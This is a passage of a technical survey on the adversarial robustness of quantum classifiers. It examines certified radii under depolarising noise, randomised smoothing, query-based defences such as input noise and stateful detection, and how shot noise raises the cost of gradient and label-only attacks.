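The encoders that Gong and colleagues propose don't protect against a customer who alters the data before it is encoded. A robustness certificate can protect against both that customer and someone who tampers with the quantum state. It is a proof that no change within a stated distance, the certified radius, alters the predicted label. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker searches, so it applies to FGSM, HopSkipJump and random guessing alike. In *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) argue that depolarising noise in a quantum circuit yields such certificates, and that more noise gives a larger radius.

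### Upper and lower limits on robustness

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the attack is weak, this bound can be much too large, as it was when HopSkipJump attacked the quantum kernel on power-grid data. A certified radius gives a lower bound on the same distance.

The simplest certificate for a quantum classifier follows from the definition of trace distance. Suppose that the classifier returns class A with probability P_A and the next most likely class with probability P_B. Changing the state by a trace distance T can lower P_A by at most T and raise P_B by at most T, so the label stays the same as long as

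T < (P_A − P_B) / 2

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.4. The argument uses no noise and no details of the circuit.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but does not move the boundary. It becomes a defence only when someone acts on it, for example by refusing to classify inputs with a small certified radius or by training the model to be more confident.

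### A certified radius from noise

Du and colleagues add depolarising noise of strength p to the circuit. With probability p, the noise replaces the state with the completely mixed state, for which each of K classes has probability 1/K. A class that would have had probability P therefore has probability

Q = p/K + (1 − p) · P

If depolarising noise acts at several points in the circuit with strengths p₁, p₂ and so on, the total strength is p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, wherever those points are. A hundred layers with 1% noise each give p ≈ 0.63.

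The limit on probability ratios that quantum differential privacy requires comes from the term p/K. For two classes, noise keeps every probability at or above p/2. It also shrinks the trace distance between two states from T to (1 − p)T, so no probability can change by more than that. The ratio between a probability before and after an attack is therefore at most

e^ε = 1 + 2(1 − p)T / p

In the worst case, an attack divides the top probability by e^ε and multiplies the other by e^ε. The label is safe if the ratio Q_A/Q_B exceeds e^(2ε), and solving for T gives the certified radius:

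r = p / (2(1 − p)) · (√(Q_A/Q_B) − 1)

Du and colleagues tested the result in simulation on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, using three of the measurements to distinguish two species. One flower scored 58.92% for its correct class without noise and 54.46% with p = 0.5. The ratio of the noisy probabilities is 1.196, and the formula gives a radius of 0.047. For a budget of 0.02, e^(2ε) is 1.04² ≈ 1.08, which is below 1.196, so the certificate holds. An iterative version of FGSM with that budget lowered the score to 52.96%, but the label stayed correct. With a budget of 0.2, well outside the radius, the attack lowered the score to 49.42% and changed the label.

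At p = 0.1 the radius is only 0.010, so the formula no longer certifies a budget of 0.02, although the attack again failed and left a score of 57.11%. Without noise, the formula gives a radius of zero because a probability can then start at zero and grow by any factor. This is a limit of the method and doesn't mean that the noiseless classifier has an adversarial example at distance zero.

### The boundary does not move

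To see whether the noise protects the classifier, compare any two classes for the same input:

Q_A = p/K + (1 − p) · P_A and Q_B = p/K + (1 − p) · P_B

Q_A − Q_B = (1 − p) · (P_A − P_B)

Since 1 − p is positive, the noise doesn't change which class has the higher probability. This holds for every input, including attacked ones, so with unlimited shots the decision boundary stays in the same place. Every adversarial example for the noiseless classifier therefore also fools the noisy one, at the same distance from the original input. In the Iris example, the attacked flower scored 49.42% with noise and would have scored 48.84% without it, so it would have been misclassified either way.

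Du and colleagues prove the same equality of labels and present it as evidence that noise does not harm the classifier. The equality also implies that noise does not help the classifier, a conclusion they do not draw. The certificates are valid and the certified radius grows with p, but the distance to the nearest adversarial example stays the same. More noise only lets the formula certify more of the robustness the classifier already had.

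Depolarising noise doesn't hide the gradient. It multiplies every slope of a two-class score by 1 − p, which leaves the signs that FGSM uses unchanged. HopSkipJump receives the same labels, and the same input changes raise or lower the scores that the Square Attack uses. Shot noise is a separate effect, but depolarising noise makes it matter more because it multiplies the gap between two scores by 1 − p. Both the owner and the attacker then need 1/(1 − p)² times as many shots to measure the gap with the same relative precision, or four times as many at p = 0.5.

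The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that the measurements for all classes have equal trace, meaning that the completely mixed state gives every class the same probability. A quantum kernel classifier that Du and colleagues also discuss doesn't satisfy this. It assigns class 0 only when every qubit is measured as 0, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024 for the completely mixed state of ten qubits. With p = 0.5, an input then needs a noiseless probability above 99.9% to stay in class 0, so the noise moves the boundary far enough to give nearly every input the same label.

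The other assumption is that the noise acts on all the qubits together. On real devices, much of it acts on individual qubits, and it weakens the parts of a score that depend on many qubits more than the parts that depend on few. For example, a score might be the sum of +0.3 from one qubit and −0.4 from a joint property of three, which gives −0.1. If the noise multiplies each part by 0.8 for every qubit it depends on, the parts become 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and −0.4 × 0.8³ ≈ −0.20, and the total turns positive. Such noise can move the boundary away from an input or towards it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will move away. In the simulations by Ajmal and colleagues, FGSM succeeded more often with noise after every gate than without it.

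### A tight condition from hypothesis testing

Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, found the largest radius that can be certified from the scores on a clean input. They treat the classifier as a test for distinguishing the clean state from the attacked one. Such a test can err by rejecting the clean state or by accepting the attacked state as clean.

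A classifier that gives the clean state label A with probability P_A makes the first error, rejecting the clean state, with probability 1 − P_A. Given that probability and the two states, quantum theory sets a minimum probability for the second error, accepting the attacked state. If this minimum exceeds one half, the classifier must give the attacked state label A more than half the time, so the attack cannot change the predicted label.

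For pure states, which contain no noise, the condition has a simple geometric form. Each state is an arrow of length 1, and P_A is the squared cosine of the arrow's angle to the region that the measurement always assigns to class A. A probability of 0.9 means an angle of 18.4°, and the probability falls to one half at 45°. An attacker therefore has to turn the arrow by at least 26.6°. The trace distance between two pure states is the sine of the angle between them, which here is 0.447. The general formula for two classes is

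r = √(½ − √(P_A(1 − P_A)))

This radius is slightly larger than the 0.4 from the simple bound. It is tight because, for any attacked state outside it, there is a classifier that has the same scores on the clean state and mislabels the attacked one. To certify a larger radius, a defender would need to use more information about the circuit.

Weber and colleagues also derive a radius for a single qubit with depolarising noise and show that it is larger than Du and colleagues' radius at every noise level when both use the same noisy probabilities. The table compares the two radii for two classifiers, one that scores 58.92% without noise, as in the Iris example, and one that scores 90% without noise.

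| Score without noise | Noise p | Score with noise | Radius, Du and colleagues | Radius, Weber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.92% | 0 | 58.92% | 0 | 0.090 |
| 58.92% | 0.1 | 58.0% | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 58.92% | 0.5 | 54.5% | 0.047 | 0.090 |
| 58.92% | 0.9 | 50.9% | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0.447 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 86% | 0.082 | 0.447 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 70% | 0.264 | 0.447 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 54% | 0.376 | 0.415 |

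The last column never rises with noise, although Weber and colleagues write that depolarising noise can enhance their bound. For a fixed noisy score, their radius does grow with p, but the score falls as p grows. Substituting Q = p/2 + (1 − p)P into their formula shows that these effects cancel exactly until the noise is strong, after which the radius shrinks. The radius of Du and colleagues grows with noise, but only towards (P_A − P_B)/2, the simple bound for the noiseless classifier. A defender who can calculate the noiseless scores gets a larger radius by leaving out the noise.

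### Certificates from a finite number of shots

In practice the defender has to estimate P_A. Weber and colleagues propose that the defender run the circuit N times, take the share of runs that returned the top class, and subtract a safety margin of √(ln(1/α)/2N), where α is the accepted risk of error. If the result is above one half, the defender uses it in the formula. Otherwise the defender issues no certificate.

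With 1,000 shots and α = 0.1%, the margin is 0.059. Subtracting it lowers an observed share of 90% to 84.1%, and the radius falls from 0.447 to 0.367. An observed share of 58.92% still gives a radius of 0.030. With depolarising noise of p = 0.5, the same input would have a share of about 54.5%. Subtracting the margin leaves less than half, so the defender could certify nothing. Noise therefore makes certification harder when shots are limited.

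This procedure suits real hardware because it needs no model of the noise. The proof holds for any physical process between the input state and the measurement, so the defender can treat the noisy device as the classifier and use the frequencies it returns. By contrast, the formula of Du and colleagues requires the value of p and assumes depolarising noise.

The same approach works on an input that someone may already have altered. The defender does not need to see the clean state, but must assume a limit on how far the altered state is from it. If the certified radius around the altered state is larger than that limit, the classifier gives both states the same label.

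A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. In 2025, Jin and colleagues used measurements on their trapped ion to calculate the minimum fidelity defined by Weber and colleagues for 100 images. Of the 88 images that received a certificate, five had the wrong label. Their circuit also loads the pixels repeatedly, so the certificate can't apply to a single input state. It instead gives a limit on changes to the final state before measurement, and converting this into a limit on changes to the pixels would require a further calculation.

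### From quantum states to features

When a customer submits classical data, the limit on an attack is how much it can change the features, so a radius in trace distance has to be converted into a change in features. With angle encoding, a classifier that is 90% confident has a radius of 0.447 whatever the number of qubits. If an attacker changes every feature by the same amount, that radius covers changes of up to 0.93 radians per feature with one feature, 0.30 with ten and 0.09 with a hundred. At fixed confidence, the allowed change per feature falls roughly as 1/√n for n features.

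With amplitude encoding and inputs scaled to length 1, the trace distance never exceeds the ℓ₂ distance, so a radius of 0.1 covers every ℓ₂ change of up to 0.1. Du and colleagues use this conversion to argue that quantum classifiers have a security advantage. In the classical method they use for comparison, the radius depends on how steeply the network responds to its input, which is often very hard to calculate. Their radius depends only on the noise, the scores and the number of measured outcomes.

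The advantage is one of convenience and doesn't require a quantum computer. An amplitude-encoded circuit that loads an image once computes a quadratic function of the pixels, and the rules of quantum measurement limit how steep that function can be. A classical program that computes the same function has the same limit and certificate.

Franco, Kempkes and colleagues (2024), in *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*, explain why certificates based on distances between states can be very conservative. In basis encoding, each bit of the data sets one qubit to |0⟩ or |1⟩. Flipping one bit moves the state by a trace distance of 1, the maximum, so none of these certificates covers even the smallest change to the data. They also construct a three-qubit classifier whose answer depends only on the last qubit. An attacker can change the other two qubits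 as much as possible without affecting the label, yet the certificate doesn't cover that change. The same problem arises with a photograph whose background is irrelevant to its label.

They overstate one objection when they write that the bound of Weber and colleagues amounts to assuming perfect accuracy on clean data. The bound only requires the predicted class to be more probable than the others, whether or not the prediction is correct.

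### Does noise help with several classes?

Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023), in *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, tested the protection on simulated amplitude-encoded classifiers. They used seven tasks, including handwritten digits with two, four and ten classes, and only white-box attacks, either FGSM or PGD. The circuits for the digits had eight qubits and 40 layers, and their accuracy on clean images was 99.6% with two classes, 90.4% with four and 80.0% with ten.

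Noise did not improve robustness in the tasks with four and ten digits, and did not significantly improve it for two digits. It raised accuracy under attack for three smaller two-class datasets, but mostly at large attack budgets, where the classifier's accuracy was already close to or below 50%. Winderl and colleagues doubt that this gain is useful. It could also arise without any protection, because a classifier that noise has reduced to giving one fixed answer is right about half the time on two balanced classes, and no attack can lower that accuracy.

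Their two-class version of CIFAR shows this clearly.

| Accuracy | No noise | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.5% | 79.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Images attacked with a budget of 0.03 | 56.0% | 58.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

At p = 0.1, accuracy under attack rose by two percentage points, which is four images out of 200 and well within sampling error. Accuracy on clean images fell by more than that.

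The experiment isn't an exact test of the theorem, however. With the noise Du and colleagues assume and exact scores, accuracy on clean images would have stayed at 82.5% for every p below 1, apart from rounding errors. The average certified radius should also have grown with p for a fixed classifier, but in the two-digit task it fell from 0.024 at p = 0.1 to 0.0015 at p = 0.5. The simulated noise must therefore have been stronger than p in the formula implies, or of a different kind. Winderl and colleagues inserted several noise channels, and the single-qubit channel they print already erases a qubit's state completely at p = 0.75. Their negative result is still relevant to hardware, where noise also acts on individual qubits and builds up over many gates.

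They also misapply the certificate to attacks with an ℓ∞ budget, arguing that the radius carries over because the ℓ∞ length of a change is never greater than its ℓ₂ length. Changing all 256 pixels by the same amount gives an ℓ₂ length 16 times the ℓ∞ length, so a radius of 0.024 covers a change of only 0.0015 to every pixel of an image scaled to length 1. For a digit drawn with 40 white pixels, that is about 1% of the brightness range.

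Adversarial training and training on randomly perturbed images brought no significant improvement for the digits either, and adding noise to adversarially trained circuits didn't change that. Winderl and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for circuit parameters that separate the classes better. Better separation would raise the noiseless scores on which all of these certificates depend. Work on noise as a defence has continued with *Decoherence as Defence and the Magnitude of Noise Regularisation* (2026), which develops a theory of noisy quantum networks for detecting network intrusions.

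### Randomised smoothing on a quantum computer

Classical randomised smoothing uses noise in a way that does move the boundary. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If a thin region of wrong answers lies close to the input, only a few copies land in it and the others outvote them. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the certified ℓ₂ radius for two classes is

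r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where p_A is the share of copies with the winning label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a share of 90%, the radius is 0.64. Depolarising noise has no such effect, because it replaces the input with a state that contains no information about neighbouring inputs.

The disadvantage is the number of copies needed, since estimating p_A to within an error a takes on the order of 1/a² classifications, or about 10,000 for an error of 0.01. A quantum computer can prepare all the altered inputs in one superposition, run the classifier on it, and use amplitude estimation, a relative of Grover's search algorithm, to estimate the share that received a given label. This takes on the order of 1/a runs of the classifier, or about 100 for the same error. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (2024) notes that earlier work claimed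 this quadratic speed-up for continuous noise, and that any such calculation must replace the continuous noise with a finite set of values.

Franco and colleagues applied the method to data in basis encoding, where the noise flips bits. They tested it on the Iris data and on GunPoint, a set of time series that they compressed to ten bits each. On Iris, quantum smoothing reached a high certified accuracy with fewer than 50 shots, while ordinary smoothing took 144. On GunPoint, they compared 20, 50 and 120 quantum iterations with 50, 100 and 500 classical samples, and the quantum version did better at every radius.

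The shot counts overstate the saving, because one quantum shot can contain many runs of the classifier. In the version Franco and colleagues used, successive circuits repeat the central step once, twice, four times and so on. If 50 shots go to each of six circuits, the step runs 50 × 63 = 3,150 times, more than the 2,500 classical samples that 50 shots are supposed to replace. The theoretical speed-up is measured in runs of the classifier, so it is unaffected, but these experiments don't demonstrate it. The experiments also ran on a simulator, where one GunPoint input took about 21 minutes on a server with 128 processor cores. Franco and colleagues warn that gate errors could affect the method on real hardware.

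The protection comes from averaging over altered inputs, which is a classical idea. If the speed-up holds on hardware, the quantum computer would calculate the same kind of certificate with fewer runs.

### Certificates in high dimensions

Liu and Wittek's theorem, in which adversarial examples get exponentially closer as qubits are added, is compatible with certificates whose radius depends on the scores P_A and P_B but not directly on the number of qubits. For a random state of n qubits and a balanced two-class measurement, the typical difference between the scores is about 1/√d, where d = 2ⁿ. The simple bound then gives a radius of 0.016 for ten qubits and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for fifty. These small radii are correct, because random states lie close to the boundary and have almost no protection against attack.

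Du and colleagues answer Liu and Wittek's theorem in a similar way. The theorem places no condition on the scores of the states it covers, while the certificate applies only to inputs that the classifier labels with enough confidence. A trained classifier can be confident about real data however many qubits it has, because the theorem rules out confidence only for most possible states.

Small margins also take many shots to verify. Distinguishing a difference of 1/√d from zero takes on the order of d shots, about 1,000 for ten qubits and 10¹⁵ for fifty. Franco and colleagues report in their literature review that Liu and Wittek similarly concluded that verifying security takes exponentially more resources as the system grows, which could cancel a quantum advantage.

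The guarantees of Dowling, West and Southwell are based on properties of the data and the circuit, not the scores for a single input, so an owner can't use them to check whether a particular input is safe at a stated distance, as a certificate would allow. Their guarantee against local attacks holds however the attacker searches, but it assumes limits on which part of the system the attacker can change. With angle encoding, changing a single feature alters a single qubit and counts as local. HopSkipJump usually changes every feature slightly, which alters every qubit.

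## Noisy answers: classical query defences and quantum shot noise

A robustness certificate holds no matter how an attacker searches for adversarial examples. A classifier's owner can also make the search harder by randomising the classifier's answers or detecting the search. Researchers developed both defences for classical models, and neither needs a quantum computer. On quantum hardware, shot noise makes the answers vary even if the owner does not randomise them.

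### Random noise on every query

A score-based attacker learns by comparing the answers to two nearby inputs. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, disturb the comparison by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every input before the model classifies it. If the attacker submits x and then x + μu, where u is a random direction and μ sets the step size, the difference between the two answers is

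f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the defender's two random draws, and ν sets their size. The attacker wants to measure the effect of μu alone.

In the 100-pixel classifier with weights of ±0.1, an attacker's step with μ = 0.01 typically moves the score by 0.01. With ν = 0.02, the two random draws together typically move the difference by 0.028, so the attacker gets its sign wrong about 39% of the time. Noise of 0.02 hardly affects an honest customer, because it rarely changes the label of an image that scores 0.4. But the attacker can take longer steps, and with μ = 0.1 the sign is wrong only 9% of the time.

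Qin and colleagues find that the ratio ν/μ determines how well the defence works. Their upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs grows as (ν/μ + 0.71)². Compared with no noise, the bound is about six times as large when the noise equals the attacker's step, and about fifteen times as large when the noise is twice the step. A higher upper bound weakens the attacker's guarantee, but it doesn't show that every attack slows down by that factor.

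In their experiments, the NES attack still succeeded on almost every image when ν and μ were both 0.01. On a real network, longer steps give a less accurate estimate of the slope at the starting point, because the loss curves. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. For the defender, larger noise lowers accuracy on clean images. Qin and colleagues reduce this drop by fine-tuning the network on noisy images. They also combined the noise with adversarial training, which improved robust accuracy against the Square Attack by up to 23.1%.

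In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) tested nearly the same defence against eight query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report that small noise neutralised most of the attacks and barely affected accuracy. Qin and colleagues warn that some earlier work overestimated how well small noise works because it ignored attackers who increase their step size.

An attacker can also send the same input many times and average the answers. Qin and colleagues tested this and found that it helps only a little. Ali, Azad and colleagues disagree in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (2025). They found the defence significantly weaker when the attacker averaged 50 answers per input, whereas earlier tests had stopped at ten. Even without averaging, the results they cite for the defence are modest. Against the Square Attack,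 a ResNet-50 with random noise kept 53.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 18.1% on ImageNet.

Ali and colleagues replace the noise with random cropping or rotation of the image. Against an attacker who averaged ten answers and had 100,000 queries, cropping kept 9.4 percentage points more accuracy than noise on ImageNet, and rotation kept 0.9 points more on CIFAR-10. When the attacker averaged 50 answers, rotation kept 4.6 points more than noise on a smaller network.

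### Watching for similar queries

Search attacks send long runs of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary customers usually don't do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, use this difference to detect attacks by storing past queries. A neural network converts each image into a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists even after a small rotation or shift. For each new query, the detector calculates the average distance to the k most similar earlier queries from the same account. If the average falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account.

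The attacker can open another account, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner measure the defence by how many accounts an attacker uses up before succeeding. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would cause a false alarm if submitted in random order. At that rate, an honest customer who sends 1,000 unrelated images has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Customers who submit several photographs of the same object would presumably trigger the detector more often. It also can't detect a transfer attack, because the attacker searches only on a substitute model, so Chen and colleagues combine it with a defence against transfer.

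After other researchers found ways around the early detectors, a new generation followed. A leading adaptive attack had reportedly never succeeded against three of the newer designs. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) tested all three again in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and found that none was fully robust. Two were vulnerable to the ordinary Square Attack with an ℓ∞ budget, which their creators had tested little or not at all. The third resisted the ordinary attack much better, but an attack designed to avoid detection succeeded on a substantial minority of images at the original budget and on most images at a larger one. Part of the weakness arises because a detector has limited memory, so an attacker can wait until it clears its records and then start again.

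The third detector also raised many false alarms on similar pictures. On German traffic signs, it mistook 91% of the images of one speed-limit sign for repeats of a different sign. With a stricter threshold, the figure fell to 32%. When the detector raises an alarm, it returns the stored answer for the earlier image, so an honest customer could receive the wrong speed limit. Random cropping made the detector harder to evade, reducing the attack's success rate from 75.5% to 49.0% in the hardest test.

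A newer detector, from *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), also tracks how the model's scores change over a series of queries, since an attack pushes them in a consistent direction. By the paper's own figures, it finds all attack sequences with a false-alarm rate of 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier detectors.

The owner of a quantum classifier can put any of these detectors in front of the circuit. An attack that uses the parameter-shift rule would also produce a pattern for them to detect, because each of its 2d queries shifts only one feature of the same input.

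### Why a quantum gradient needs so many shots

Shot noise resembles the random noise defence, but the classifier's owner can't switch it off. In *When cheap gradients fail*, Li, Thapa and colleagues calculate how much work it creates for an attacker. They assume a white-box attacker who knows the trained circuit but has to run it on quantum hardware to find the gradient with respect to the d input features.

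Suppose that the attacker spends s shots on each feature, or R = ds in total. Each component of the estimated gradient then has a random error with variance σ²/s, where σ² depends on the circuit and the measurement. The errors in different components point in unrelated directions, so the squared length of the total error is dσ²/s. If the true gradient g has the same length in every dimension, adding features drowns it in noise unless s grows too. For small errors, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is on average

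cosine ≈ 1 − (d − 1)σ² / (2s‖g‖²)

With σ² = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and 100 features, 1,000 shots per feature (100,000 in total) give a cosine of 0.95. With 400 features, the same cosine takes about 4,000 shots per feature (1.6 million in total), so the total grows 16-fold when the number of features quadruples.

Li and colleagues analyse a version of FGSM that takes one step of ℓ₂ length ε along the estimated gradient. Compared with a step along the exact gradient, it raises the loss by too little. The shortfall is

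ε(d − 1)σ² / (2s‖g‖)

To keep the shortfall constant, s has to grow in proportion to εd, and the total R in proportion to εd². If ε is fixed, R grows as d². If the attacker may instead change each pixel by a fixed amount, the ℓ₂ budget ε grows as √d, so R grows as d^(5/2).

The higher exponent comes from requiring the attack's shortfall from a perfect step to stay constant. When ε grows as √d, the benefit of a perfect step grows at the same rate, so keeping the shortfall constant requires a more precise attack as d increases. An attacker who only wants to succeed half the time needs a constant angle instead, and for that goal Li and colleagues again obtain d².

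The laws assume that the loss is linear over the whole step, the errors are independent and normally distributed, the noise is small compared with the gradient, and the gradient's length doesn't change with d. Li and colleagues say that the first three assumptions favour the attacker, so relaxing them can only make the attack harder. Their own measurements contradict this for linearity, since curvature slightly reduced the damage that noise did to the attack in their larger circuits.

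Measuring several components of the gradient in the same run would reduce the number of runs needed. But Li and colleagues cite a theorem that only a constant number of components can be measured together if the circuit is flexible enough to perform almost any operation on its qubits. Less flexible circuits may allow more.

### Simulations with up to 784 pixels

Li and colleagues tested the laws on simulated circuits with 4 to 10 qubits and 200 layers. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images at sizes from 16 pixels to the full 784. For each size, they varied the number of shots and measured how far the noisy attack fell short of the exact one.

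The shortfall shrank in proportion to 1/s, as predicted. But the total number of shots needed to hold it constant grew as d^3.00 on MNIST and d^3.07 on Fashion-MNIST, faster than d^(5/2), because the circuits had barren plateaus. Their gradients shrank as the circuits grew, roughly as d^(−0.73) on MNIST. After correcting for this, Li and colleagues found that the number of shots needed per feature grew as d^1.46 on MNIST, close to the predicted d^1.5. The steeper growth is a doubtful benefit for the defender, since shrinking gradients also make a circuit harder to train, and a circuit designed to avoid barren plateaus would have the lower exponent.

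An attack on a 784-pixel image took around 500 million shots to achieve about 85% of the exact attack's effect on accuracy. At 100 microseconds per shot, that would take 15 hours for one image and 17 years for all 10,000 MNIST test images.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained classical convolutional networks with similar numbers of parameters. They measured how many predictions a model could make with the resources needed to compute one gradient.

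| Pixels | Classical network | Quantum circuit, MNIST | Quantum circuit, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.4 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 6.1 | 21 | 28 |
| 256 | 5.4 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 784 | 4.4 | 50,000 | 77,000 |

The contrast in growth is clear, but the individual quantum values mean little. They are based on 100 shots per prediction and a gradient accurate enough that the attack falls short by at most one unit of loss. In the paper's figures for 784 pixels, even a step along the exact gradient raises the loss by less than 0.1, so an attacker who did nothing would meet that standard. The table implies 5 million shots for a 784-pixel gradient, a hundredth of the number needed for the attack that took 15 hours.

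Attacks with several steps are harder to analyse. Li and colleagues ran five steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack on images of 16 to 121 pixels. The most effective number of shots per feature rose from about 600 for 25 pixels to 40,000 for 121. For three of the four image sizes, the attack was up to 0.9 percentage points stronger with moderate shot noise than with exact gradients, perhaps because the noise helped it escape from poor solutions. They also derived a number of shots guaranteed to be enough for a many-step attack, but it grows at least as fast as d¹⁶, and an attacker may need far fewer.

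### Twelve pixels on an IBM processor

The hardware test used a four-qubit circuit on ibm_boston, a 156-qubit processor. The circuit classified MNIST digits reduced to 3 × 4 pixels. Li and colleagues chose 100 images that the circuit classified correctly in simulation, estimated the gradients on the processor, and attacked each image with an ℓ₂ budget of 1.0.

| Accuracy under attack | 2 shots per feature | 2,048 shots per feature | Exact gradient |
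|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients from a simulator with shot noise | 46.3% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Gradients from the processor | 42.2% | 14.0% | not available |

Shot noise clearly weakened the attack, and gate errors weakened it only a little more. With 8,192 shots per circuit, half the gradients from the processor had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the exact ones. The classifier's accuracy under attack stayed a few percentage points above the exact-gradient result because device errors slightly changed the gradient's direction, which more shots can't correct.

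Judging by the same numbers, shot noise offers little protection at this size. With two shots per feature, or 24 in total, the attacker fooled the classifier on more than half the images. Li and colleagues describe the directions found with so few shots as nearly random, so a change of 1.0 must have been large enough to cross the boundary even in many poor directions. With 2,048 shots per feature, an attack takes about 25,000 shots, or 2.5 seconds at 100 microseconds per shot.

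Li and colleagues used the processor only to obtain the gradients and classified the altered images in an exact simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work against a classifier whose outputs contain shot noise.

### An attacker with a simulator

Li and colleagues note that shot noise protects against a white-box attacker only if the circuit is too hard to simulate. An attacker who knows the circuit and can simulate it can get the exact gradient by backpropagation with little computation. All of the tested circuits could be simulated. A sensible attacker would therefore simulate the 784-pixel classifier on an ordinary computer instead of running quantum hardware for 15 hours, as Ajmal and colleagues simulated their four-qubit intrusion detector.

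Li and colleagues expect the growth rates to carry over to circuits that are hard to simulate, but their own design would need images with about 10¹⁵ pixels to reach 50 qubits. It assigns each pixel to one of the 2ⁿ basis states of n qubits, which is as compact as amplitude encoding, so even large images fit into circuits that are easy to simulate. A hard-to-simulate circuit for realistic data would need an encoding with far fewer features per qubit, and the paper doesn't test one at that scale.

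A black-box attacker doesn't know the circuit, so they can't simulate it directly. The answers they get by querying the service contain shot noise whatever the size of the circuit.

### Gradient-free search with noisy answers

Li and colleagues state that their laws apply only to attacks that measure gradients. The laws therefore don't cover transfer attacks, which need no shots on the target until the attacker submits the finished input, or searches that only compare scores or look for a changed label.

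SPSA lies in between because it estimates a gradient from as few as two queries. Li and colleagues note that shot noise then spreads over all d components and that long steps introduce errors from curvature. They leave open whether the method lowers the exponent.

A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that each shot returns +1 or −1 and the average score is close to zero. To get an estimate whose error is as long as the gradient itself, the parameter-shift rule takes about d²/‖g‖² shots. SPSA takes about

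d² / (δ²‖g‖²)

shots, where δ is the ℓ₂ length of its step, as long as the score is nearly linear over that step. If δ stays fixed, both grow as d². If the attacker changes every feature by a fixed amount c, then δ = c√d and the number of shots grows only in proportion to d. With 784 features and c = 0.1, SPSA would need about an eighth as many shots as the parameter-shift rule. With c = 1/32, which matches the perturbation budget that Li and colleagues used, it would need slightly more. The saving therefore depends on how far the score stays linear, which differs from circuit to circuit.

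A label-only search needs the correct sign of the average score m. If the service takes the majority of s independent shots, the probability of a wrong label is at most

exp(−s m² / 2)

To guarantee an error of at most 1%, s has to be about 9.21/m², which is 37 shots for m = 0.5, 921 for m = 0.1 and 92,100 for m = 0.01. The formula overestimates the number needed, since about 540 shots would be enough at m = 0.1, but the number does grow as 1/m².

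Boundary attacks send most of their queries where m is small. Suppose the score changes steadily by 0.8 along the line between a clean input and a misclassified one. A point 1/64 of the line's length from the boundary has m = 0.0125, and a reliable label there takes about 59,000 shots. Each halving of the distance quadruples the number of shots. At HopSkipJump's recommended precision of one part in 21,952, a single label would take about 7 billion shots, so an attacker on quantum hardware would need a much coarser search.

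The attacker doesn't need every label to be right, however, because HopSkipJump averages many labels and random errors partly cancel. At a boundary point of a 784-feature classifier where a step straight along the gradient would change m by 0.1, a random step of the same length typically changes m by only 0.0036. With exact labels, 100 such random steps give a direction whose cosine with the gradient is about 0.27. Guaranteeing that each of those labels has at most a 1% chance of being wrong would take 72 million shots in total. If the attacker instead uses a single shot at each point and tries more points, about 4.8 million shots give the same cosine. If the service returns the majority of 1,000 shots, the attacker needs about 7,600 queries, 76 times as many as without shot noise.

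Shot noise thus slows down even a label-only attacker, who could ignore the zero gradients produced by the gradient masking of 2018. In this example, with steps of length 1, estimating the direction takes roughly as many shots as measuring the gradient to the same accuracy with the parameter-shift rule. The calculation assumes an ideal flat boundary and covers one method of search, so it isn't a lower bound on the number of shots a gradient-free attack needs. Attacks that make large changes and look for large effects, as the Square Attack does with its early patches, need fewer shots for each comparison.

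### Who pays for the shots

Li and colleagues argue that the attacker is at a disadvantage because the owner computes gradients only during training, while the attacker needs new ones for every input. This is true if the attacker rents the hardware, but a service that charges by the query has to run the shots itself. The 7,600 labels in the example above take 7.6 million shots, or about 13 minutes of the service's computing time at 100 microseconds per shot.

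The service decides how many shots to run for each answer, and a low number makes the answers less reliable for its customers. A classifier that is confident about ordinary inputs, with m around 0.5, can answer reliably with 37 shots. But a legitimate input with m = 0.1 would get the wrong label about 27% of the time. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer could exploit this by moving an input part of the way to the boundary and submitting it about four times. The random noise defence has the same trade-off.

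Repeated queries average out shot noise. If the service returns scores, ten answers based on 1,000 shots each contain the same information as one based on 10,000. The average converges to the exact expectation value of the circuit on that device. With input noise, it converges instead to the model's average score over nearby inputs. This is only a limited obstacle, because the attacker has to fool that same averaged model.

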